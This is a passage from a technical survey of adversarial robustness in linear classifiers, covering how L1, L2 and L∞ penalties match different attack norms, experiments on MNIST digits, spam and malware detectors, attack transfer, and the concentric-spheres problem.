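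Their first theorem gives the damage from an attacker who pays a price, set by a constant C, for larger perturbations. For uncorrelated features, the rise in loss is

Σ [(C s_j²/(C s_j² − 1))² − 1]

For a fixed total variance, the rise in loss is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 4 and two features whose variances add up to 2, the rise is 1.6 when both variances are 1, but 35 when they are 1.7 and 0.3. This loss measures how badly the fitted normal distributions describe the altered input, so the theorem does not directly give the adversarial error.

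The second theorem describes adversarial training. For small budgets, training recovers the true means but replaces each variance s² with

½s² + t + √(ts² + ¼s⁴)

where t depends on the budget and is zero without an attack. As the budget grows, the learned covariance becomes more like the identity matrix. Take variances of 0.16 and 0.000016, as for the centre and edge pixels. With t = 0.01 they become 0.18 and 0.010, so their ratio falls from 10,000 to 17. The largest deviation angle that any pair of class means could produce falls from 89° to 63°.

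Ilyas and colleagues described adversarial training as imposing a prior on the features the classifier learns. An L2 penalty on raw inputs has a similar effect, since μ in the squared-error formula also adds a multiple of the identity matrix to S.

This model gives a reason to doubt that adversarial vulnerability is mainly a symptom of overfitting. Its classifier uses the true distribution and makes as few errors as possible on clean data, yet it can still be vulnerable because low-variance features are useful. Tanay and Griffin would call its adversarial examples type 1, so tuning λ for accuracy would not remove them.

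The harm from this mismatch has no upper limit in linear regression. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) studies gradient descent that stops early, which behaves much like ridge regression with a penalty that weakens as training continues. With unlimited data and an L2 attacker, the best stopping time gives an expected squared error under attack at most 1.69 times the lowest possible. For attackers who can change some features more easily than others, Scetbon and Dohmatob constructed examples in which even the best stopping time gives an error arbitrarily worse than the lowest possible.

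In one of these examples, two independent features have variance 1, and the true weights are (0.1, 1). The attacker can change the first feature alone by up to 10 or the second alone by up to 0.1, with a combined limit of (δ₁/10)² + (δ₂/0.1)² ≤ 1. Ridge regression shrinks both weights by the same factor, and its best error under attack is 0.91, compared with 0.036 from dropping the first weight. The first feature contributes little to the prediction, but the attacker can use it to shift the output by 1.

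Scetbon and Dohmatob's remedy is to rescale the inputs according to what the attacker can do. If r_j is the largest change the attacker can make to feature j alone, dividing that feature by r_j leads to the penalty

λ Σ r_j² w_j²

which in this example is λ(100w₁² + 0.01w₂²). The best stopping time then comes within the same factor of 1.69 of the optimum. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* reaches the same rule for linear classifiers by bounding the gap between training and test error under attack. As a Gaussian prior, the rule means a variance proportional to 1/r_j², which is narrowest for the inputs that the attacker can change most easily. Standardising uses s_j in place of r_j, and the two can be very different.

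### When the attacker uses another norm

An L∞ attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, which an L2 penalty controls only loosely. Consider two classifiers for images with 784 pixels. One gives a single pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, while the other gives every pixel a weight of 1/28. Both have ‖w‖₂ = 1, so they incur the same L2 penalty, but ‖w‖₁ is 1 for the first and 28 for the second. To bring an image's score from 1 to 0, the attacker needs ε = 1 against the first classifier but only about 0.036 against the second. This is the largest gap possible with 784 pixels, because for n pixels ‖w‖₁ lies between ‖w‖₂ and √n·‖w‖₂.

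The matching penalty for an L∞ attacker is λ‖w‖₁, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. An L1 penalty often sets many weights to exactly zero, but an L2 penalty seldom does, because it squares each weight and a very small weight therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty.

For example, take one point of each class, at x and −x, where x has one strong feature of 1 and 100 weak features of 0.1 each. Three penalties give the following classifiers, scaled so that both points have a score margin of 1.

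| Penalty | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | L∞ distance to boundary | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| L∞ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 11.0 |

Each penalty gives the greatest distance against the attack it matches, as the dual-norm result for separable data predicts. The L1 penalty is the best of the three against an L∞ attacker but the worst against an L1 attacker.

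Khoury (2019) analysed a larger problem of this kind in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*. One feature equals the label, ±1, and two others are always 1. Each positive example also has one feature that is zero in every other example, and each negative example has five. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm. As the training set grows, the L2 distance from new examples to this solution's decision boundary approaches 1, but the L∞ distance approaches only 1/4.

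The difference comes from the weights. The label feature has a weight close to 1. Each feature that belongs to a single training example has a tiny weight, but there are so many that the absolute values of these weights add up to about 3. So ‖w‖₁ is about 4, while ‖w‖₂ stays close to 1. A classifier that uses only the label feature has a distance of 1 under both norms. It is also the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm, so training with an L1 penalty would find it as the penalty's strength shrinks towards zero.

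An L2 penalty can be a good defence against L∞ attacks in some cases. In regression with uncorrelated features of equal variance, Scetbon and Dohmatob proved that shrinking all the true weights by the same factor is nearly optimal if the weights are similar in size. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, uniform shrinkage can be arbitrarily bad. For features with unequal variances, they derived a nearly optimal alternative that shrinks each weight towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to the feature's variance, and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero. This removes low-variance features first, whereas a penalty on standardised inputs penalises the weights of those features only lightly, when the weights are measured in the original units.

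### Matched penalties in experiments

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* compared penalties on artificial data with 100 normally distributed features and labels from a random linear rule. The ratio of features to training examples ranged from 1 to 32, with three random seeds per setting. Models trained with the L1 penalty withstood the largest L∞ attacks, those with the L2 penalty the largest L2 attacks, and those with the L∞ penalty the largest L1 attacks. The gaps widened as the ratio increased. Because the attacks were on training points, the results confirm the geometric relationship between penalties and attacks but do not show how well the protection carries over to new data.

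The choice of training algorithm had the same effect without any explicit penalty. On separable data, gradient descent approaches the classifier most robust to L2 attacks. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, approaches the one most robust to L∞ attacks, and sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, approaches the one most robust to L1 attacks. The way the weights are written can also change which attacks the classifier resists best. A two-layer convolutional network without nonlinearities computes a linear function, but gradient descent on its layers leads to the classifier most robust to attacks that limit the size of each frequency component of the perturbation.

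In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) used more realistic tasks. They trained SVMs with five penalties to detect spam from 200 words and malicious PDF files from 114 keyword counts. Each training set had 500 examples, and they averaged the results over five repetitions. Spammers want to change as few words as possible, so the L1 norm is a natural measure of their effort. For an email with a score of 3, two changes may be enough to reach the boundary if the heaviest word has a weight of 1.5, but the spammer needs at least ten if no weight exceeds 0.3.

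An L∞ penalty tends to equalise an SVM's weights. The SVM with this penalty was the most secure on both tasks, and its performance declined more slowly than the standard SVM's as the attacker changed more features. On an image of a handwritten 9, the standard SVM resisted an L2 attack better, while the L∞ version resisted an L1 attack better. Demontis and colleagues did not test L∞ attacks. They also chose each SVM's settings partly to favour evenly spread weights, so the results may not apply to classifiers tuned for accuracy alone.

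Even weights make a classifier slower and harder to interpret, because it has to use every feature. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a mixture of L1 and L∞ penalties, which gave up some security in exchange for many more zero weights. On the PDF files, this classifier was more secure than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even. They attributed this to attackers being able to add keywords to a PDF but not safely remove them, a difference their measure of evenness did not take into account.

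Engineers can also enforce sparsity in the input instead of the weights. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) analyses a preprocessing step for signals that have only K significant components out of N. The paper proves that, for linear classifiers with random weights, this step reduces the effect of an L∞ attack to roughly K/N of its original size, or about a sixteenth when 50 of 784 components are significant.

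The penalty matched to the attack is not always the best one on new data. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* compares penalties of the form λΣ|w_j|^r in adversarial training against L∞ attacks, with normally distributed features and the best λ for each r. An L1 penalty (r = 1) beat an L2 penalty (r = 2) when data were scarce and the attack budget was large. With one example per feature, the best r moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grew, so neither penalty was optimal for intermediate budgets. The L2 penalty suits the distribution of these data, but the L1 penalty suits the attack, which matters more as the budget grows.

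### What a matched penalty requires

To choose such a penalty, an engineer has to know how hard each input is for the attacker to change relative to the others, and whether the attacker will make many small changes or a few large ones. Some constraints, such as the one on PDF keywords, do not correspond to any norm. On separable data, a matched penalty close to zero gives the most robust classifier for the training points whatever the attack budget ε is, but the best penalty for new data can depend on ε.

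The right strength also depends on the data. For linear regression under L2 attacks, Scetbon and Dohmatob cite a result by Xing and colleagues that the optimal weights come from ridge regression with a λ that depends on the true weights and the covariance of the inputs. Neither is known before training. Scetbon and Dohmatob therefore propose estimating both from the data, then minimising an approximation to the error under attack. For any norm, the resulting error is at most 1.12 times the lowest possible, plus a term that shrinks as the estimates improve. The engineer must still specify the attacker's norm and budget.

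## Measured effects of stronger penalties on digit classifiers

In theory, a stronger L2 penalty turns the boundary towards the nearest-centroid direction, which helps against some attacks but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Experiments on real images show how large both effects are. The earliest, reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), came before both the linearity account and the tilting account. In that paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples and studied mainly deep networks, but they also attacked three linear classifiers that differed only in the strength of the penalty.

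### Ten digits and three penalties

The linear models were softmax classifiers for all ten MNIST digits, and pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. For each model, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to each training image that would make the model misclassify it, then averaged the root-mean-square pixel change across images.

| λ | Training error | Test error | Change per pixel for 100% error | Equivalent L2 norm |
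|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |

The first increase in λ made the change needed to cause a misclassification about 60% larger and raised clean error by 2 percentage points. The second made it another 40% larger and raised clean error by more than 10 points. Szegedy and colleagues included λ = 1 as an extreme case to test whether adversarial examples would still exist, and found that they did.

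Even the model with the weakest penalty did almost as well on test images as on training images, so it was hardly overfitting. The stronger penalties therefore had little overfitting to remove, and they lowered accuracy as they increased robustness. The models' adversarial examples would be type 1 in Tanay and Griffin's scheme. The experiment does not cover penalties close to zero, where overfitting would matter more.

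The same models were much more accurate on images with random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel is about five times as large as the adversarial changes that made the first model misclassify every image, but that model misclassified only 15.6% of the noisy images. The error was 11.3% for λ = 0.01 and 22.7% for λ = 1, so the middle penalty gave the lowest error under heavy noise, although it was not the most accurate on clean images.

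### 3s and 7s at an L∞ budget of 0.25

In 2018, Galloway and colleagues revisited the 2014 logistic regression experiment, using the same digits, attack and budget. They set one model's initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, the nearest-centroid direction, and trained it for 10,000 steps with an L2 penalty of λ = 0.05. They trained others from random weights for 50,000 steps with a much stronger penalty.

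| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of class means | 5.2% | about 60% |
| Same start, then L2 penalty, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 penalty, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 penalty, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

The third row is weak evidence for the penalty, because the starting weights had already achieved almost the whole improvement and training changed them little. The optimiser, Adam, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.00001 would usually move it by no more than about 0.1. The random starts are a better test. From these, training with a strong L2 penalty can produce a similarly robust classifier, but it adds about 2.4 percentage points of clean error.

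The table also suggests that a still stronger L2 penalty would not help much. As λ grows, the boundary approaches that of the nearest-centroid classifier, and the second row puts the adversarial error in that direction at about 60%. λ = 3.25 may already be close to the limit. If the penalty was the usual squared norm added to an averaged loss, it corresponds to a λ of about 40,000 for a summed loss, since MNIST has some 12,400 training images of these two digits. Tanay and Griffin's SVM deviated by only 4° at a similar strength. (The formula in the paper shows the norm without the square, so the conversion is uncertain.)

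A result from *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) helps to explain why the nearest-centroid direction remains so vulnerable. It concerns two balanced normal classes with means μ and −μ, and an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε. If the features are independent with equal variances, the best classifier of any kind is linear, and its weights are

wᵢ = μᵢ − min(μᵢ, ε)

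for positive μᵢ, with the signs reversed for negative ones. The attacker can completely erase any feature whose mean is smaller than ε, so the best classifier ignores it. The nearest-centroid classifier has wᵢ = μᵢ and keeps them all.

Suppose that 20 pixels have a mean of 0.4 and 700 have a mean of 0.02. The nearest-centroid classifier gives the class mean a score of 3.48, and an attacker with ε = 0.25 can lower it by 5.5. Most of that reduction comes from the 700 weak pixels. The best classifier gives each of the 20 strong pixels a weight of 0.15 and the rest zero. The class mean then scores 1.2, which the attacker can lower by only 0.75. Real digits do not follow this model, but they also have many pixels near the edge of the image that differ only slightly between the classes. Galloway and colleagues suggested that cropping the images or removing the weights on border pixels would make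 the classifier more robust.

The formula also fits the L1 penalty's better result, because that penalty matches an L∞ attacker and removes small weights. With λ = 32, the L1 penalty reduced the adversarial error to 25%, which was lower than with adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues gave this result as a warning that a defence can do well at one budget under one norm and still have an obvious weakness.

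### Changing a few pixels

One attack set a small number of pixels to 1 at the positions where the adversarially trained model and an L1-penalised model had their largest positive and negative weights. Changing about 20 of the 784 pixels made the adversarially trained model no better than chance. The undefended model resisted this attack but not the L∞ attack, and the L2-penalised model resisted both reasonably well.

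The ranking agrees with the theory of matched penalties, but the comparison favours the L2 penalty. The attack used the weak points of two models and applied the same pixel changes to every model, so it was not the worst attack on the undefended or L2-penalised model. A fair comparison would use the most damaging pixels for each classifier, which are easy to find for a linear model.

Adding a weak L2 penalty (λ = 0.05) to adversarial training with ε = 0.25 did not help. Training reached the same solution with or without the penalty, regardless of whether it started from the class means or from random weights.

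### Are the remaining errors ambiguous images?

An adversarial error of 59% still looks like a failure. Galloway and colleagues argued that changes of this size make the digits ambiguous "even for human vision". They pointed out that the average 3 is visible in the altered 7s, and the average 7 in the altered 3s. Their examples do not establish that ambiguity causes the errors, because the classifier still correctly labelled every image they printed. They also reported no test with human readers.

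The adversarial training results provide a stricter test. For a linear classifier, the L∞ attack is the worst possible within the budget. The adversarially trained model classifies 71% of the test digits correctly under this attack, so it also classifies those digits correctly under any other perturbation of that size, including the ones that fool the L2-penalised model. The L2-penalised model fails on 59% of the digits, while the adversarially trained model can fail on at most 29% of the same altered images. For at least 30% of the test digits, then, the altered image fools the L2-penalised model but not the other linear classifier. These images still contain enough information to identify the original digit, whether or not a person could recognise it.

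The geometry of the data supports the same conclusion. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* calculates the minimum error of any classifier under attack. Two images of different classes conflict if their distance is at most twice the attacker's budget ε, because the attacker can turn both into the same image. The calculation pairs up as many conflicting images as possible, and any classifier must get at least one of each pair wrong. At an L∞ budget of 0.25, a 3 and a 7 conflict only if they differ by at most 0.5 at every pixel. This is rare when most pixels are either ink or blank, and the paper describes the two classes as very well separated under this norm.

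After the attack, a blank pixel has a value of at most 0.25 and a fully inked one at least 0.75. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 restores both, so only the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes can come out wrong.

Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, tested more elaborate preprocessing on 3s and 7s. They expressed each image as a combination of wavelets, which are small localised patterns, and kept only the largest 2% of the coefficients. An ordinary linear SVM was 98.2% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under an L∞ attack. An SVM retrained on the simplified images was still 94.6% accurate against an attacker who knew about the preprocessing. The attack budget was 0.25 on pixels ranging from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.125 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

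A linear SVM can therefore fail on every image at half of Galloway and colleagues' budget, even though nearly all the images remain recognisable. The 94.6% figure may be too favourable, because the attack assumes that the perturbation does not change which coefficients survive. Marzi and colleagues found that this assumption held approximately for the settings that worked best.

Other experiments give the ambiguity argument some support. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes MNIST images that researchers altered within the budget that a robust network was supposed to withstand. People gave some of these images a new label, but the network wrongly kept its original prediction. An earlier study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), used 40 human judges and 100 images to check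 whether such changes altered the digit. A perturbation within a norm budget can therefore change an image's true class. But these researchers looked for perturbations that would change a person's answer, whereas the attack on a linear classifier only moves the image in the direction set by the classifier's weights.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the calculation of unavoidable error to several classes and to loss functions that account for confidence as well as errors. It uses 50 images each of 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. The unavoidable risk rises as larger perturbations are allowed. This small sample contains fewer similar pairs of images than the full dataset, so the true unavoidable risk could be higher.

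Ambiguity may explain some of the 59%, but at least half of it comes from the classifier.

### Robustness takes longer to learn

Galloway and colleagues tested only a few penalties. In 2019, Megyeri and colleagues tested logistic regression with penalty strengths from 0 to 1 in ten steps. They used two datasets. One contained MNIST 3s and 7s, with about 6,000 images of each digit. The other contained two artificial, normally distributed classes with 6,000 examples each, a standard deviation of 2 in every feature and means that differed by 1 in every feature. They used versions of both datasets with different numbers of features, and scaled the penalty with that number to keep its influence comparable.

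The digit experiments measured the average L2 distance to the boundary, divided by √n, instead of the adversarial error. At every image size, this distance kept rising with the penalty up to the largest value tried, while accuracy tended to fall. All the accuracies lay between 94.5% and 99.5%, so the strongest penalty reduced accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The written objective sums the loss over all examples, but training used batches of 32, so the penalties are hard to match exactly to those in other experiments.

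In the artificial classes, the features are independent and equally variable, so the nearest-centroid classifier has both the highest accuracy and the largest average margin. Training came close to the best value of both in almost every case, and the exceptions occurred when the penalty was weak and the dimension was high.

The exceptions show that a classifier can become accurate long before it becomes robust. With 784 features, the class means are 28 apart, and the best boundary lies 14 from each. A boundary that passes through the midpoint but is tilted 60° from the best one lies 7 from each mean. That is still 3.5 standard deviations, so the clean error is 0.02%, or less than one expected mistake in the 2,000 test examples. Turning the boundary to the best direction would double its distance from the means but hardly change the measured accuracy.

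The training loss does little to drive that turn. Once the weights are large and the classes well separated, nearly every example has a large score margin and the loss is close to zero, which is known as saturation. Megyeri and colleagues found that, with a penalty of 0.0001, the optimiser then received only a very weak signal.

In all the runs, distance converged much more slowly than accuracy, so the stopping rule matters. The runs used thresholds of 10⁻⁴, a common default, and 10⁻¹⁰. With no penalty, even the smaller threshold stopped training on the high-dimensional artificial data before it reached the best boundary.

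On the digits, with little or no penalty, the distance rose at first and then fell as the weights grew and noisy examples gained influence, so stopping earlier would have given a more robust classifier. On the artificial data, stopping earlier makes the classifier less robust. An experiment that compares penalties at a fixed number of training steps may therefore measure incomplete training as well as the effect of the penalty.

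### Larger differences at small budgets

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports the most favourable results for the L2 penalty, comparing a weak and a strong penalty for several types of model. Each of ten repetitions used 5,900 training images and 1,000 test images of MNIST 8s and 9s, and the attacker's perturbations were limited in L2 norm.

The paper repeats the comparison with classifiers that detect Android malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The classifiers trained on 30,000 apps. The attacker tried to disguise 1,000 malicious apps by adding features, but removed none because that could break the malware. In the following table, the smaller budget is an L2 norm of 1 for the digits and five added features for the malware, and the larger budget is twice that. Each cell gives the result for the weak penalty, then the strong one.

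| Task and model | λ | Error without attack | Error at smaller budget | Error at larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear SVM | 0.005 → 50 | 3% → 2% | 96% → 19% | 100% → 79% |
| Digits, logistic regression | 0.05 → 0.5 | 2% → 2% | 89% → 60% | 100% → 98% |
| Digits, ridge classifier | 1 → 10 | 3% → 3% | 100% → 83% | 100% → 100% |
| Malware, linear SVM | 0.005 → 50 | 13% → 12% | 98% → 27% | 100% → 56% |
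| Malware, logistic regression | 0.05 → 0.5 | 7% → 7% | 84% → 57% | 97% → 90% |
| Malware, ridge classifier | 1 → 10 | 8% → 8% | 99% → 34% | 100% → 92% |

The ridge classifier minimises the squared difference between the score and the label, so its λ is not directly comparable with those of the other models. On both tasks, the SVM improved the most in absolute terms at the smaller budget. Its λ increased 10,000-fold, compared with tenfold for the other two models.

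For the digit SVM, the stronger penalty reduced the adversarial error by 77 percentage points without raising the clean error. Tanay and Griffin's account predicts this result for type 2 examples, which come from overfitting. A penalty strength of λ = 50 also gave the lowest test error in their sweep on 3s and 7s. For one digit shown in the paper, the smallest successful perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.45 against the weakly penalised SVM and 1.7 against the strongly penalised one.

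The advantage shrinks quickly as the budget grows. At an L2 budget of 2, the strongly penalised SVM failed on 79% of the digits, and at a budget of 5 every linear model failed on all of them. With 30 added features, 95% of the malware evaded the strongly penalised SVM.

The results show no loss of accuracy, partly because the researchers chose settings that gave similar test accuracy. They did not test penalties strong enough to reduce it. The comparison shows that robustness can improve greatly without a loss of accuracy, but not how much a still stronger penalty would improve robustness or reduce accuracy.

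In the malware test, the attacker changes a few features, and an L2 penalty is not the matching choice for that kind of attack. A strong L2 penalty still helps because it discourages very large individual weights, so each added feature lowers the score by a smaller fraction. The earlier tests on spam and PDF files by Demontis and colleagues do not measure this effect because they compared penalties with different norms, not different strengths.

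### Attacks on penalised models transfer better

A strong penalty also makes a classifier more useful to an attacker who wants to fool other models. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for their λ = 1 classifier fooled a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 48.1% of the images, compared with 2% for those made for the λ = 0.0001 classifier. However, the perturbations for the λ = 1 classifier were more than twice as large.

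*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* removes this difference by limiting every attack to the same size. At an L2 norm of 2, attacks crafted against a strongly penalised SVM fooled other classifiers 69% of the time on average, compared with 22% for attacks crafted against a weakly penalised one. The weakly penalised SVM's boundary depends heavily on chance features of its training set, which other models do not share. A strong penalty brings the SVM's weight vector closer to the direction between the class means, which many classifiers use.

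Keeping the weights secret does little to protect a strongly penalised linear classifier, because an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute and use it to design the attack. On the digits, the strongly penalised SVM had an error of 70% under this attack, compared with 79% when the attacker knew its weights.

### Small networks

A little weight decay also makes neural networks more robust, but by less. In the transfer study, with an L2 attack budget of 1 on the 8s and 9s, a network with two hidden layers had an error of about 34% without weight decay and 19% with it. The strongly penalised linear SVM was about as robust at this budget as the network with weight decay, although non-linear models were less vulnerable in general in the study.

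Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs with and without an L2 penalty of 0.001. Under L∞ attacks of up to 16 brightness steps out of 255, the penalised network was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate. Under larger attacks, the unpenalised network did better, but accuracy was only about 15%. Unlike the linear experiments, these results do not isolate the rotation of a single boundary, because rescaling one layer's weights can interact with the other layers.

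### Gains and costs

The experiments use different data, budgets and measures of robustness, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable across rows. The row for Galloway and colleagues uses the 2014 baseline, which other researchers trained.

| Study and data | Change in L2 penalty | Clean error | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, ten digits | λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 | 7.4% → 9.4% | Change per pixel for 100% error: 0.062 → 0.10 |
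| Szegedy and colleagues, ten digits | λ from 0.01 to 1 | 9.4% → 20% | Change per pixel for 100% error: 0.10 → 0.14 |
| Galloway and colleagues, 3s and 7s | Baseline to λ = 3.25 | 1.6% → about 4% | Adversarial error at L∞ budget 0.25: 99% → 64% |
| Megyeri and colleagues, 3s and 7s | 0 to 1 | Rises by less than 5 points | Average distance to the boundary keeps rising |
| Megyeri and colleagues, normal classes | 0 to 1 | No conflict with robustness | Distance close to its best value, except with weak penalties in high dimensions |
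| *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, 8s and 9s, SVM | λ from 0.005 to 50 | 3% → 2% | Adversarial error at L2 budget 1: 96% → 19% |
| *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, malware, SVM | λ from 0.005 to 50 | 13% → 12% | Adversarial error with five added features: 98% → 27% |

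## A noise-free counterexample: two concentric spheres

Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting for tilted boundaries, and their clearest examples contain noise that no good classifier should fit. The concentric-spheres problem has no noise, and a simple rule separates the classes perfectly, but trained classifiers still have adversarial examples. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) trained a linear classifier on a version of this problem and concluded that careful regularisation did not help. If that holds generally, an L2 penalty cannot cure adversarial vulnerability even in an ideal case.

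### Spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced this problem. Half the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and half over the surface of a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier must tell which sphere an input lies on. Only the distance from the centre matters, so the ideal boundary is a third sphere between the two.

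In 500 dimensions, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then searched for errors by repeatedly changing an input to raise the loss and moving it back onto its own sphere after each change. The input's true class never changes, so any misclassified point is a real error on a valid input. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error the search found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

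Gilmer and colleagues proved that rare errors on the inner sphere must lie close to most of its points. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

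This limit applies to any classifier that makes errors, but some classifiers make none. A simpler network in the same paper has the boundary

α₁z₁² + … + α_n z_n² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It is free of errors exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3² = 0.592 and 1. With an unlimited supply of new training points, the network learned such a solution. With 1 million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 α values were outside the range (the paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another). Typical inputs still get the right label because the deviations average out over 500 terms. When training started from a perfect solution, the average loss kept falling, but the worst loss rose sharply and errors reappeared after 1,000 steps.

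Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite the spheres as proof that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. The perfect solution contradicts that reading.

The theorem does not carry over directly to real images either. Gilmer and colleagues used hyperplanes to cut off two regions of the MNIST image space and treated each region as a set of errors. One hyperplane crosses a direction in which digits vary widely. The region beyond it contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.6 from a digit. The other crosses a direction of low variance, and its region contains only 0.01% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 0.084. A lower error rate on digits can therefore go with much worse robustness, as Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries predicts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes high-dimensional geometry as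 unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### A linear classifier on squared coordinates

No linear classifier can separate the spheres in the original coordinates, because one surrounds the other. Bekasov and Murray therefore gave logistic regression the squares of the coordinates:

φ(x) = (x₁², …, x_D²)

The squared coordinates add up to the squared distance from the centre, which is 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one. Equal weights and a threshold between these values give a perfect classifier. Unequal positive weights make the boundary an ellipsoid, which may cut through one or both spheres.

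The experiment used 500 dimensions and 1,000 training points. The classifier made no errors on 100,000 validation points, which puts its error rate below 10⁻⁵. However, a search over the sphere found points that the classifier misclassified with more than 99% confidence. Adding an L2 penalty did not solve the problem, but using a large training set did.

In this experiment, "adversarial error" means the highest probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class anywhere on the sphere, at any distance from the starting point. A value above 0.5 means that the classifier misclassifies at least one point, but it does not measure how common such points are or how close they lie to ordinary inputs.

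### Large weights are not the obstacle

Bekasov and Murray argued that the penalty fails because the "true" solution for separable classes has large weights, which the penalty discourages. Confident predictions do require large weights, but a classifier can be correct without them. A classifier with every weight equal to 0.001 and a threshold of 0.00135 has the same spherical boundary as one with weights of 1,000 and a threshold of 1,350.

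An L2 penalty favours evenly spread weights. When the weights are on the squared coordinates, the penalty therefore pulls the boundary towards a sphere, which is the correct shape here, although the training data can pull it away again.

The experiment is also weak evidence about strong penalties. The only prior width the paper reports for this model is σ = 100, which corresponds to λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a summed loss. scikit-learn's default, λ = 0.5, is 10,000 times as strong. The paper calls careful regularisation unhelpful but shows no comparison of penalty strengths.

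### How much data a strong penalty needs

A calculation can partly fill this gap. Suppose that all the weights are positive. On the inner sphere, the highest score is the largest weight, which the classifier gives to the point one unit along that coordinate's axis. On the outer sphere, the lowest score is 1.69 times the smallest weight. A threshold can separate the two spheres completely only if

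largest weight / smallest weight < 1.69

In two dimensions, weights of 1 and 2 fail this test. The inner point (0, 1) scores 2 and the outer point (1.3, 0) scores 1.69, so no threshold can have the outer point above it and the inner point below it. The condition matches the range of α values that Gilmer and colleagues derived. It assumes their radii of 1 and 1.3, because Bekasov and Murray do not state theirs.

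As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the differences between the class means, the nearest-centroid limit. With unlimited data, all 500 differences would be the same and the boundary would be a sphere. With 1,000 training points, chance makes them unequal:

- On a sphere of radius r in 500 dimensions, 500·xᵢ² has a mean of r² and a variance of about 2r⁴. The true difference between the class means, in these units, is 1.69 − 1 = 0.69.
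- With 500 points per class, the standard deviation of the estimated difference is √((1.69² + 1²) × 2/500) = 0.124, or 18% of 0.69.
- The largest and smallest of 500 normally distributed values typically lie about 3.04 standard deviations from the mean, so the weights run from about 0.31 to 1.07.

The ratio is about 3.4, twice the condition's limit of 1.69. To meet the limit, the standard deviation has to fall by a factor of 2.13, which takes 4.5 times as much data, or about 4,500 training points. At that size the typical ratio only just meets the limit, so many training sets would still exceed it.

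Bekasov and Murray also normalised the squared coordinates before training. If this meant dividing each one by its standard deviation sᵢ, the weights in the original units are proportional to the mean difference divided by sᵢ². Chance variation in sᵢ² partly cancels the variation in the mean difference, because an unusually large value on the outer sphere raises both. The relative spread of the weights falls from 18% to about 15%, and the required number of points to about 3,400.

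| Training points | Estimated ratio, squared coordinates | Estimated ratio, normalised squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 4,500 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

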